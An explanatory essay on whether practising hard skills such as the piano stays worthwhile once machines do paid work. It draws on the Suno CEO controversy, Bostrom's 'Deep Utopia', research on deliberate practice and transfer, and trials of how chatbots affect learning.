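# Whether learning skills stays worthwhile when machines do the useful work

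## What is being asked, and the different reasons for learning a skill

People learn difficult skills for many reasons, and one of the most common is that somebody will pay for the result. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made it possible to imagine an economy in which nobody would, because machines do the work better or more cheaply. Philosophers of work and well-being can ask whether practising something hard would still be worthwhile in such an economy, and psychologists can help answer by measuring some of the benefits that people claim for practice. Some people argue that struggle builds abilities, a sense of agency and achievements that matter even if nobody pays for them, while others argue that automation removes the need for many skills and that people lose little by letting them go.

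### The dispute over Suno

Both positions came up in an argument about music in January 2025. Mikey Shulman is a co-founder and the chief executive of Suno, whose software turns a typed description into a finished song. He told Harry Stebbings, the host of the venture capital podcast 20VC, that it is "not really enjoyable" to make music now (*Mikey Shulman, CEO @Suno*, 2025). He said that it takes a lot of time and practice, and that the musician has to get very good at an instrument or at production software. He thought that "the majority of people don't enjoy the majority of the time" they spend on it, according to 404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don’t Like Making Music*.

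Shulman explained the remark by saying that he wanted to give the joys of making music to a billion people, not build a tool that made existing musicians ten per cent faster. The Daily Dot's *CEO of AI music platform claims ‘it’s not enjoyable to make music’* recounts the exchange that followed. Stebbings objected that running is also unpleasant at first, and that people come to love it once they have built up muscle. Shulman answered that most people stop running before they get that far. This is a better argument than the remark that made the headlines, because Shulman grants that practice is eventually rewarding and points out that most beginners quit too early to find it so.

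Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025) reports that he also expected taste to matter more and more in art, and skill "a lot less". He hoped for a music business with far more participants, and for music that resembled a video game, which nobody half plays the way people half listen to a song. He had turned down AI video companies that asked Suno for background music, and he considered endless streams of songs made to suit only one listener "extremely antisocial". So Shulman was claiming that people could take part in making music without the years of training, not recommending that they sit back and listen.

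Musicians were mostly hostile, but for different reasons. Some denied the premise. MusicRadar's *It’s not really enjoyable to make music now* highlights one listener's comment that playing and writing are fun and "not a chore that we want to optimise away". Ge Wang, who teaches music and computer science at Stanford University, largely accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. In *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable*, he observes that musicians do spend far more hours in practice rooms than on stage, but that gamers also pick punishingly hard games and hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes. He thinks the difficulty is often what makes these activities fulfilling, and he compares Suno to a firm that tells mountaineers how unpleasant climbing is while selling helicopter tickets to the summit. He likens prompting for a song to lying on the couch and telling somebody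 else how to play your video game, which he allows might be enjoyable but is a different experience from playing.

Practice needs little defence if it is fun. But if Wang is right that much of it is not, its defenders have to explain what people gain from the unpleasant hours and whether they could gain it more easily.

Shulman soon took back his wording. On 13 January he wrote that he had expressed an idea badly and had not meant to discourage anyone from learning music, according to Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised*. "Clearly, I wish I had said different words," he told the Associated Press a year later, in an interview carried in WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*. He said that perfect music takes a lot of repetition and that not every minute of it is enjoyable, though he plays every day for fun. He thus kept his observation about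 practice, with which Wang agrees. Shulman's own history fits both sides of his exchange with Stebbings. He started the piano at four and dropped it. He took up the bass guitar at twelve, played in rock bands through high school and college, and counts some of that among the best moments of his life.

### Eight reasons for learning the piano

The piano is a good test case because people learn it for different reasons. The most obvious is income, which pianists earn by performing, accompanying and teaching. A beginner may also want to hear music at home, such as a Chopin nocturne, and before recordings existed someone in the house had to play it. Another reason is the abilities that practice develops. Some are specific to the piano, such as reading two staves at once or moving the hands independently. Parents often hope practice will also develop more general ones, such as patience or concentration.

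Many people play because they enjoy it. Some value the experience of making something happen with their own hands, such as finally playing a passage that was impossible two months earlier. Psychologists call this experience the sense of agency. Self-efficacy is their term for the wider belief that one can bring about results by one's own actions. Achievement is separate from the experience, since having learned the nocturne properly, despite its difficulty, may be worth something even to a pianist who feels flat afterwards. Playing well also brings standing, from admiration at a party to a prize in a competition. And music gives people something to share, such as a duet, carols at Christmas or a child's recital for the grandparents.

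Philosophers sort reasons like these by two kinds of value. A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine getting the same result another way. A pianist who plays only for wages would have no reason to continue after inheriting an equal income, but one who wants to have mastered a nocturne would still need to practise, because an inheritance can't provide that mastery.

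Learning a skill for income is purely instrumental, and so is practising in order to have the music. Learning for the abilities it brings is also instrumental, but not economic. A woman who can sight-read a hymn at a funeral, or who picks up the organ quickly because she already plays the piano, has got something useful out of her lessons although nobody pays her. Those uses would remain if paid work ended. People who treat "useful" and "paid" as the same thing will miss this and conclude too quickly that a skill without a market has only sentimental value.

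The remaining reasons are harder to classify as instrumental or intrinsic. People mostly want standing for the company, confidence or opportunities it brings, although some seem to want it for itself. Enjoyment is the usual example of something good in itself, which makes playing music a means to it, but an unusual one, because the pleasure of playing a fugue cannot be had any other way. A sense of agency feels good and may also make a person more willing to try other things. Sharing music can help a friendship and can also be part of the friendship itself. Achievement has the strongest claim to intrinsic value, though philosophers disagree about how strong that claim is.

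This sorting shows where Shulman and Wang disagree. A machine can compete with practice only when practice is a means to something else. Suno produces a song faster, which is all that a person who wants a song could ask for. Wang thinks many people want to make the song themselves, and Suno's speed doesn't give them that.

### How far automation has gone

As of December 2026, machines do a fast-growing share of paid work, and most people still have to earn a living. The Remote Labor Index measures AI performance on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human judges compare each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional. When the index first came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).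 In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, which *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) distinguishes from the share of jobs that AI could take over. Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Employment has changed much less. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, but unemployment was 4.0 per cent and 61.8 per cent of adults were working or looking for work (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026), which means that about 59 per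 cent of adults had a job. The labour force did lose a million people over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), but that total does not show how many left because of AI.

The question about the piano is therefore what reasons for practice would remain if machines did the useful work. It is not a reason to give up a skill that earns someone a living today.

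### Post-work and post-instrumental worlds

"If machines did the useful work" can mean two different things. In a post-work world, machines do nearly all paid work, but people must still learn, exercise and look after one another themselves. A child who wants to play the piano still has to practise scales, because no machine can practise for her. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) also describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort, and people don't need to make an effort even to stay healthy or learn.

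Bostrom's examples are deliberately extreme. As Hammerton (2024) reports in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, they include tiny robots that could condition a person's body during sleep and AI-directed brain editing that could put knowledge and skills into the mind without study. In that world the child could wake up able to play. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, which means being unneeded as a worker, from deep redundancy, which means being unneeded for almost anything one might do. He regards shallow redundancy as a relatively superficial problem and spends most of the book on deep redundancy.

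In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom mentions earning money for the rent and brushing one's teeth among the necessities that now give shape to a life. These examples help distinguish a post-work world, which removes the need to earn rent money, from a post-instrumental world, which also removes the need to brush one's teeth.

The table shows how the eight reasons for practising the piano fare in each world at first sight.

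| Reason for practising | Kind of value | Post-work world | Post-instrumental world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Instrumental, economic | Gone | Gone |
| Having the music | Instrumental | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Abilities gained | Instrumental, not economic | Stands | Gone |
| Enjoyment | Mainly intrinsic | Stands | Stands |
| Sense of agency | Both | Stands | In doubt |
| Achievement | Intrinsic, if the claim holds | Stands | In doubt |
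| Standing among others | Mainly instrumental | Stands | In doubt |
| Sharing music with people | Both | Stands | Mostly stands |

Only two of the reasons in the table change much when paid work ends, and recordings had already weakened one of them. Most of the losses come when a post-work world becomes post-instrumental, so the argument that practice is pointless once people can acquire skills overnight has little bearing on a world that is only post-work.

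Several entries are less certain than they look. The abilities row holds in a post-work world only if piano practice builds abilities that people go on using, and if machines have not taken over the occasions for using them. Enjoyment remains a reason in both worlds, but Bostrom expects pleasure of every kind to be plentiful in a post-instrumental world, so there it would favour the piano only for people who want the particular pleasure of playing it.

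Social standing looks like a durable reason to learn a skill because it is scarce by nature. Bostrom points out that two billionaires cannot both own the world's biggest yacht, however rich the economy becomes, and two pianists cannot both be the best in town. But if anyone could acquire a virtuoso's technique overnight, technique would no longer distinguish pianists, and they would have to compete over something else.

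Sharing music is most likely to remain a reason to learn an instrument when listeners care who is playing. Spencer Greenberg, who conducted the interview, gives the example of a friend who has an AI write a wedding speech. The speech may be very good and still disappoint the couple, who wanted the friend's own thoughts. Bostrom agrees that such cases are common. Grandparents at a recital similarly want to hear their grandchild, so a better recording of the piece wouldn't be a substitute. But Bostrom also raises the possibility that AI companions will become better company than most people, which would leave fewer listeners for the grandchild.

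Agency and achievement are in doubt for the same reason. In a post-instrumental world, a pianist who spends a year working at a sonata knows she could have had the same ability by morning. She can rule out the shortcut, as golfers rule out carrying the ball to the hole by hand. But golfers do not need the ball in the hole for anything, whereas a beginner at the piano usually wants to be able to play. Every day for a year, she would have to refuse a quick way to get something she wants.

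## How practice builds a skill, and how far the gain carries over to other abilities

Practising the piano makes people better at it, but psychologists disagree about how much of the difference between a good pianist and a brilliant one comes from practice. They disagree even more about whether practising the piano improves abilities unrelated to music.

### Learning a hard passage

Near the start of Chopin's Nocturne in B-flat minor, the pianist has to play eleven notes with the right hand in the time the left hand plays six. A pianist learning the passage reads the notes, imagines roughly how they should sound, and tries them. She hears the right hand arrive late and feels her fourth finger slip off a black key, so next time she starts the run sooner or changes the fingering. Greco, Desantis and colleagues (2026) describe playing as a repeated loop of this kind in *Musical Instrument Practice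 as Sensorimotor and Motor–Cognitive Skill Training in Healthy Aging*. The player predicts the sound and feel of a movement, makes the movement, compares the result with the prediction and adjusts. The loop may take a moment when she is correcting one late note, or several days when she is reworking a whole phrase.

Learners can easily misjudge how their performance compares with what they were aiming for. A beginning music student who can't hear that her run is uneven will repeat the mistake until it becomes a habit, which is one reason to have a teacher.

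After enough corrected attempts, she treats the eleven notes as three or four groups, each fitting under one hand position, and later as a single gesture. Psychologists call such groups chunks, and the best-known evidence for them comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage. He had learned to recognise arrangements that occur in chess, but his memory was not better in general.

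With practice, a pianist can eventually play a run of notes with little conscious attention. She can then listen to the melody and decide how loudly to play it, instead of worrying about where her fourth finger will land.

### The shape of the learning curve

Repetition makes the passage quicker and cleaner, but by smaller and smaller amounts. For decades psychologists summarised this pattern with the power law of practice:

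T(N) = T(1) × N^(−b)

Here T(1) is the time a task takes on the first attempt, T(N) is the time on attempt N, and b is larger for people who learn faster. Suppose the pianist needs 60 seconds to play the passage on her first attempt, including stops and restarts, and that b is 0.3. Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, each tenfold increase in practice halves her time. She needs 30 seconds on the tenth attempt, 15 on the hundredth and about 7.5 on the thousandth. The nine attempts after the first cut her time by 30 seconds, while the last 900 cut it by only 7.5. A real pianist stops speeding up when she reaches the tempo she wants, so a realistic curve levels off above zero.

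Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that the power law describes averages better than individual people. They examined 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and an exponential curve fitted better than a power curve in every unaveraged data set. On an exponential curve, each repetition removes the same proportion of the time that practice can still remove, while on a power curve that proportion shrinks as practice continues.

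Averaging across learners can make exponential learning look like a power law. For example, two pianists might each be able to cut 50 seconds from their time on a piece. One halves the time left to cut every 10 repetitions and the other every 100, so each improves at a constant proportional rate. But the average time left to cut takes about 26 repetitions to halve and another 74 to halve again, because the fast learner accounts for most of the early improvement and soon has almost nothing left to gain.

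Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort later returned to the question with Nathan Evans in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They found that a delayed exponential curve, in which improvement starts slowly before reaching its steady rate, fit best in a clear majority of the tasks they examined. A power curve has much larger gains at the very beginning (NU Psych News, 2018).

Shulman describes beginners who quit before practice becomes rewarding. If learning followed a power law, they would already have had their fastest improvement, but if it starts with a delay, they may quit just before they would have improved fastest. These researchers timed responses in laboratory tasks, however, so their curves are a poor guide to progress over five years of piano lessons.

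### When difficulty helps

A pianist who plays a run twenty times in a row will usually sound much better by the end of the session. Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued since the 1990s that this improvement is a poor measure of how much she has learned. He uses the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that slows performance during practice but improves later retention or use. Examples include spreading practice over several days and recalling material instead of looking at it again.

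In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke gave students a short prose passage and four five-minute periods to learn it. Some students read it in all four periods. Others read it in the first period and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, without rereading it. The rereaders were more confident that they would remember the passage, and five minutes later they recalled 83 per cent of it, compared with 71 per cent for the students who had practised recall. A week later, the rereaders recalled 40 per cent and the other group recalled 61 per cent.

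Piano music differs from prose, but a pianist can also try closing the score and playing from memory. She can leave a run until tomorrow or alternate it with another passage. These methods may make today's session sound worse.

Bjork adds that a difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Roediger and Karpicke's students could already recall most of what they had read. A student who had understood none of it would have spent the fifteen minutes with nothing to write. Sticking keys, a smudged score and a sonata far beyond her level also slow a piano pupil's practice, but they don't make her rehearse anything she will need later. She loses nothing by replacing the smudged score with a clean one, so only some kinds of struggle are worth defending.

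### How much practice explains

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) made the strongest case that practice matters with their study of violinists in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They used the term deliberate practice for effortful work designed to improve performance. Strictly, it means practice aimed at a specific weakness, with feedback and repeated correction, so playing through one's favourite pieces does not count. They compared three groups of ten violinists in West Berlin: students whom their professors thought capable of solo careers, other good students, and students training to be music teachers. By age 18, the best group had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good group for 5,300 and the future teachers for 3,400.

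Ericsson and colleagues concluded that even differences among elite performers closely follow the amount of deliberate practice. They also thought such practice was not enjoyable in itself, which is roughly what Shulman said. But the students reported their practice hours from memory, and the comparison could not show whether practice caused the differences in skill, since a child who improves quickly may practise more because she is improving.

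Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014). Differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance at games, about a fifth in music and sport, around 5 per cent in education, and 1 per cent or less in the professions. Macnamara called practice important but "less important than has been argued", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Becoming an Expert Takes More Than Practice*. The researchers suggested that starting age and working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind, might also matter.

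These percentages describe differences between people. They do not mean that a fifth of a pianist's skill comes from practice, since someone who had never practised could not play the nocturne at all.

Ericsson objected that Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald had counted as deliberate practice many activities that lacked individual goals or immediate feedback. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell recalculated the figure from studies that met their own criteria and got 29 per cent of the variance, or 61 per cent after correcting for unreliable measurement. Critics answered that Ericsson had defined deliberate practice inconsistently, sometimes requiring a teacher to design it and sometimes not, which made his theory hard to test.

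In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the 1993 violin study with 39 players and also examined the teacher's part in practice. By the age of 20, the least accomplished violinists had practised for about 6,000 hours, while the good and the best violinists had both practised for about 11,000. Practice time accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 48 per cent in 1993, according to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019). Teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance than practising alone, and the violinists considered it less relevant to their improvement. This makes it harder to blame the weaker results on a lack of teacher-designed practice.

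An amateur who wants to play better than she did last year can ignore most of this dispute, because it is about why one conservatory student plays better than another.

### Why the gain might stay at the piano

Psychologists call it near transfer when practising one skill improves a similar one, as when a pianist learns the organ quickly. Far transfer is improvement in an ability that has little in common with the practised skill, as would happen if playing the piano made someone better at arithmetic. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that transfer depends on how similar the two tasks are. Schellenberg and Lima (2023), in *Music Training and Nonmusical Abilities*, think later research has supported them.

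Chunks are a good reason to expect narrow transfer. A pianist who has mastered Chopin's run has learned patterns of notes and hand positions that don't appear in long division. Expertise can be specific even within one activity. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, cite a study in which chess masters did about one standard deviation worse at recalling positions, or finding the best move in them, when the positions came from openings they did not normally play.

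The case for transfer is that practice also uses general abilities, which may grow with use. Reading a score while coordinating two hands takes attention and working memory, and a player has to suppress wrong movements. Greco and colleagues consider some transfer plausible for this reason, but point out that practice at one task may not improve another that makes the same demands.

### Who takes music lessons

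Musically trained people often do better than others on tests of memory, reading and reasoning. The gap in IQ between children with and without music lessons can be as large as one standard deviation, or 15 points, according to Schellenberg and Lima. They find a gap that large suspicious, because even fairly successful programmes for raising IQ produce much smaller gains.

Selection is the simpler explanation for the link between music lessons and intelligence. Children who take lessons for a long time tend to have better-educated parents, higher family incomes and higher IQs, and to be more open to new experiences. If practice raised intelligence, it would also be hard to explain why amateurs with music training do better than untrained people on tests of cognitive ability, while professional musicians, who have the most musical experience, do not.

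Genes may influence both who practises and who does well on cognitive tests. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* reports that genetic scores associated with cognitive performance also predict how much people practise music. But the association was tiny, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education.

Identical twins allow a better test because they have nearly the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. If music practice raised IQ, the twin who had practised more should score higher. But Miriam Mosing and colleagues found in *Investigating cognitive transfer within the framework of music practice* (2016) that musically trained twins did not have higher IQs than their untrained co-twins.

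Mosing's group had earlier studied 10,500 Swedish twins for *Practice Does Not Make Perfect*. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the variation in how much people practised. The link between practice and musical ability was also mostly genetic. However, the researchers measured how well people could hear differences in rhythm, melody and pitch, not how well they played, so despite its title the study is not evidence that pianists can do without practice.

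### Trials of music lessons for children

Experiments can separate selection from causation more directly because the researchers decide who gets lessons. Sala and Gobet combined 54 experimental studies of 6,984 children in a meta-analysis of whether music training improves cognitive skills or school results. Overall, children who received the training gained slightly more than those who did not.

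The measured benefit of music training depended on the comparison group. Some researchers compared music with no new activity, so any benefit might have come from novelty or a teacher's attention. Others used an active control, in which the comparison group also took up something new, such as dance. The benefit was close to zero in studies with active controls, and also in studies without them if the researchers had assigned children at random. Sala and Gobet concluded that music training has no real effect on general cognitive skills or schoolwork.

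Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They noticed that some control groups had practised nearly the same skills they were later tested on. In 18 of the comparisons, children in the control group practised phonological skills, such as recognising the sounds within words, and then took a phonological test. The music group therefore needed far transfer to match a control group that needed only near transfer.

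Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons like this, along with studies that had not tested the children beforehand and a few unusually influential results. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so 0.1 would be 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

| Analysis | Effect of music training |
|---|---|
| Sala and Gobet, all studies | 0.184 |
| Sala and Gobet, no active control, not randomised* | 0.246 |
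| Sala and Gobet, no active control, randomised* | 0.064 |
| Sala and Gobet, active control | 0.056 |
| Bigand and Tillmann, all remaining studies | 0.234 |

*After removing unusual studies and results.

Bigand and Tillmann were right that some comparisons were unfair, but their own estimate is not conclusive. Removing those comparisons raised the overall effect only from 0.184 to 0.208, and most of the further increase to 0.234 came from dropping studies without an initial test. The 0.234 estimate also combines studies with and without active controls, so it may include some benefit from novelty or attention. Bigand and Tillmann found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of study, but that does not show that there is none.

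Even an effect of 0.234 would be modest. It would move a child from the middle of a group of a hundred up about nine places. Bigand and Tillmann argue that this is still worthwhile for a cheap activity that children enjoy. But these results give a parent who mainly wants a child to read better no reason to choose piano over reading lessons. In the 21 comparisons that Bigand and Tillmann removed, the children who trained directly for the test did at least as well as those who learned music.

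More recent meta-analyses have often been favourable. *Boosting executive function in children aged 3–12 through musical training* (Cai, Kang and Xu, 2025) found an effect of 0.35 on executive function, which includes resisting impulses and switching between tasks. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* (Lu, Shi and Musib, 2025) found similar benefits in ten studies of younger children. But favourable meta-analyses often include studies that critical reviewers consider uninformative, as Neves, Martins and colleagues point out in *Does music training improve emotion recognition and cognitive abilities?* The two largest randomised trials that Sala and Gobet included, one of which tested Venezuela's El Sistema music programme, found no effect on cognitive or academic skills.

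Neves and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 110 Portuguese schoolchildren. They randomly assigned two classes to music, two to basketball and two to no extra training. The music classes improved more in fine motor control and memory for sounds, both close to what musicians practise. They gained no advantage in reasoning, executive function or recognising emotions. With only two classes in each group, an unusually good class could have affected the results, and Covid-19 closures cut the training from 18 months to about 13. Still, the results are what we would expect if practice mainly improves abilities close to the one practised.

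These trials are short compared with learning an instrument. Half the studies in Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis gave children no more than about 30 hours of training, which a keen pianist might do in a month. Sala and Gobet found no sign that longer training worked better, while Cai and colleagues found that it did. A decade of practice might have effects that a school term does not, but the evidence from professional musicians and twins offers little support for that idea.

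### The English chess trial

Parents and schools have had similar hopes for chess, which looks closer to mathematics than music does. John Jerrim and colleagues tested them in *Chess in Schools* (2016), a trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools. They randomly assigned 100 primary schools, with about 4,000 pupils aged nine and ten, either to receive 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups' scores in national mathematics tests differed by 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the chess pupils did no better in reading or science.

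The trial could have missed a benefit that faded within the year, but anyone who recommends chess to improve children's mathematics presumably wants the improvement to last longer.

### Piano lessons for older adults

Some people also take up the piano in retirement, hoping to keep their minds sharp. *Individualized piano instruction enhances executive functioning and working memory in older adults* describes an early trial of 31 people aged 60 to 85, about half of whom received piano lessons. After six months, the piano students had improved more than the control group on two tests that involve speed and attention. But the trial was very small, and later researchers made stricter comparisons.

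In the Keys to Staying Sharp trial, researchers randomly assigned 268 older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, to twenty 90-minute sessions of either piano lessons or classes in listening to music. The piano group did no better than the listening group on tests of hearing, cognition or everyday tasks.

A much longer trial, in Hanover and Geneva, enrolled 155 retired people with almost no musical training, according to *Music interventions in 132 healthy older adults enhance cerebellar grey matter*. They had an hour's lesson every week for a year and were supposed to do at least half an hour of homework on five days a week. Half learned the piano, while the others studied music without playing it. *Effects of a One-Year Piano Practice Intervention on Cognitive Flexibility* reports that both groups improved on several measures of cognitive flexibility, and that the pianists did slightly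 better on some of them. But Greco and colleagues note in their review that the people whose playing improved most were not the ones whose flexibility improved most. If learning to play had caused the gain in flexibility, one would expect the two to improve together.

The pianists gained more in fine control of each hand, including on tasks they had not practised. Greco and colleagues also found an advantage for piano lessons on some cognitive tests, such as repeating digits backwards in the Hanover and Geneva trial, but no advantage on many others. In another trial, piano students and people who did computer exercises both improved in working memory and processing speed, although the piano students had an advantage in one test of switching between categories of words.

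The more dependable result is that older people can learn to play the keyboard. In one study, 68 beginners took online lessons for a year and still had several of the skills six months after the lessons ended. They also became faster at tapping with two fingers but not with one, so practice seems to have improved their coordination between fingers rather than the speed of each finger.

Somebody in a post-work world who practises music to gain useful abilities can therefore expect to sight-read a hymn, accompany a friend or find her way around an organ, but she can't count on better reasoning or arithmetic. If she wants those, she would do better to practise them directly. These trials mostly tested memory, reasoning and schoolwork, so they don't settle whether persistence carries over. Schellenberg and Lima think researchers should pay more attention to the social and emotional effects of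 making music, particularly in groups, which people can enjoy even without far transfer.

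## What happens to a skill when a machine does the task

A pianist improves by trying a passage, hearing what went wrong and trying again. People learn algebra, programming and the streets of a new town in much the same way. A machine can now supply the result in all these cases without the attempts, and a learner who relies on it may finish sooner but know less.

### Which part of practice the tool removes

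Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool. A shopping list is a harmless example because shoppers aren't trying to improve their memory. A learner, however, may hand over the part of the task that would have taught her something.

A guitarist who turns each peg until the needle on an electronic tuner is in the middle gets a well-tuned guitar without ever comparing two pitches, so her ear doesn't improve. If she tunes by ear before looking at the needle, she finds out how far off she was, and she may learn faster than she would without a tuner.

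A student who asks a chatbot to solve an equation skips more than the guitarist does. She doesn't choose a method, so she can't find out that she chose the wrong one and correct her mistake. She can still read the solution, but the students who reread a text in Roediger and Karpicke's study were overconfident about how much they would remember.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates two quantities that people often confuse. Y is the quality of what a person produces with the tool. The change in what she can do without it is

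ΔK = K1 − K0

where K0 is her unaided ability beforehand and K1 is her unaided ability after a period of use. A better tool can raise Y immediately, but it raises ΔK only if she learns something from using it. A student who could have solved four problems out of ten by herself might copy nine correct answers and learn less than she would have learned from her six failures.

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it. A fifteen-year-old who has always had a chatbot may never learn to solve quadratic equations, while her mother may have learned at school and forgotten. The mother is probably better off, because people usually relearn things faster than they learned them the first time. Researchers can study failure to learn by comparing pupils who learn with and without a chatbot, but to study skill loss they would have to test the same people before and after they started using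 one.

### School mathematics with a chatbot

For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

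The researchers varied only how the classes practised. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had a version of it that teachers had helped design. The researchers gave that version the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints instead of answers. The table shows average marks out of 100.

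| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot* | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints* | 64.5 | 31.7 |

*The textbook average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. Average exam marks were low, so the 17 per cent fall was about five marks out of 100. The chatbot that gave hints more than doubled practice marks. Its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had only a textbook, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm.

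GPT-4 often gave wrong answers, but these don't seem to have done the pupils much harm. Pupils most often asked it for the answer, and when the researchers sent the same request ten times for each practice problem, only 51 per cent of the replies were correct. Pupils misled by these errors should have done especially badly on exam problems similar to the ones GPT-4 got wrong, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this. They concluded that pupils were using the chatbot as a crutch. If so, today's far more accurate models would not solve the problem, and they might make copying more tempting.

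Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others. But they took the exam straight after practising, and the sessions covered only about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics, so some may have caught up later.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui waited longer before testing students. He randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates in Brazil to study ideas from AI and machine learning either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5 per cent and the other group 68.5 per cent. The published statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test, so differences in who dropped out of each group could explain part of the gap. The test also measured recall, which is only part of having a skill.

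### Programmers and their errors

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked more closely at what learners do with AI. They recruited 52 people who already programmed in Python and gave them two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The researchers let everyone search the web and asked them to finish as fast as possible. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

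The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, and they did worse on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, while InfoQ (2026) gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a gap of 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This fits the tasks themselves, where the typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and only one with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to learn what they had misunderstood to fix them.

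Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
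| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code learned the least, even though they took the longest. People who retyped the assistant's code took longer than people who pasted it but scored no better, so the extra time alone did not help them learn. The seven who asked only about concepts used the assistant much like a manual, and they still had to write and fix the code themselves.

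The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. The experiment also lasted only about an hour. A programmer who needed Trio for her job would use it for months and have more reason to understand it, but she too might be tempted to hand the work over to the assistant. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

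Some people learn more with an unrestricted assistant. Fan's review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to one raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Most of the gains came from people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

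### Studying when nobody is watching

Experiments show what AI can do to learning, but not how much it has changed ordinary homework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that the student has to solve by moving things on the screen.

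In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, and the researchers found no change among ten-year-olds. Students did not get faster at word problems under supervision, which suggests that the fall was not simply due to greater efficiency.

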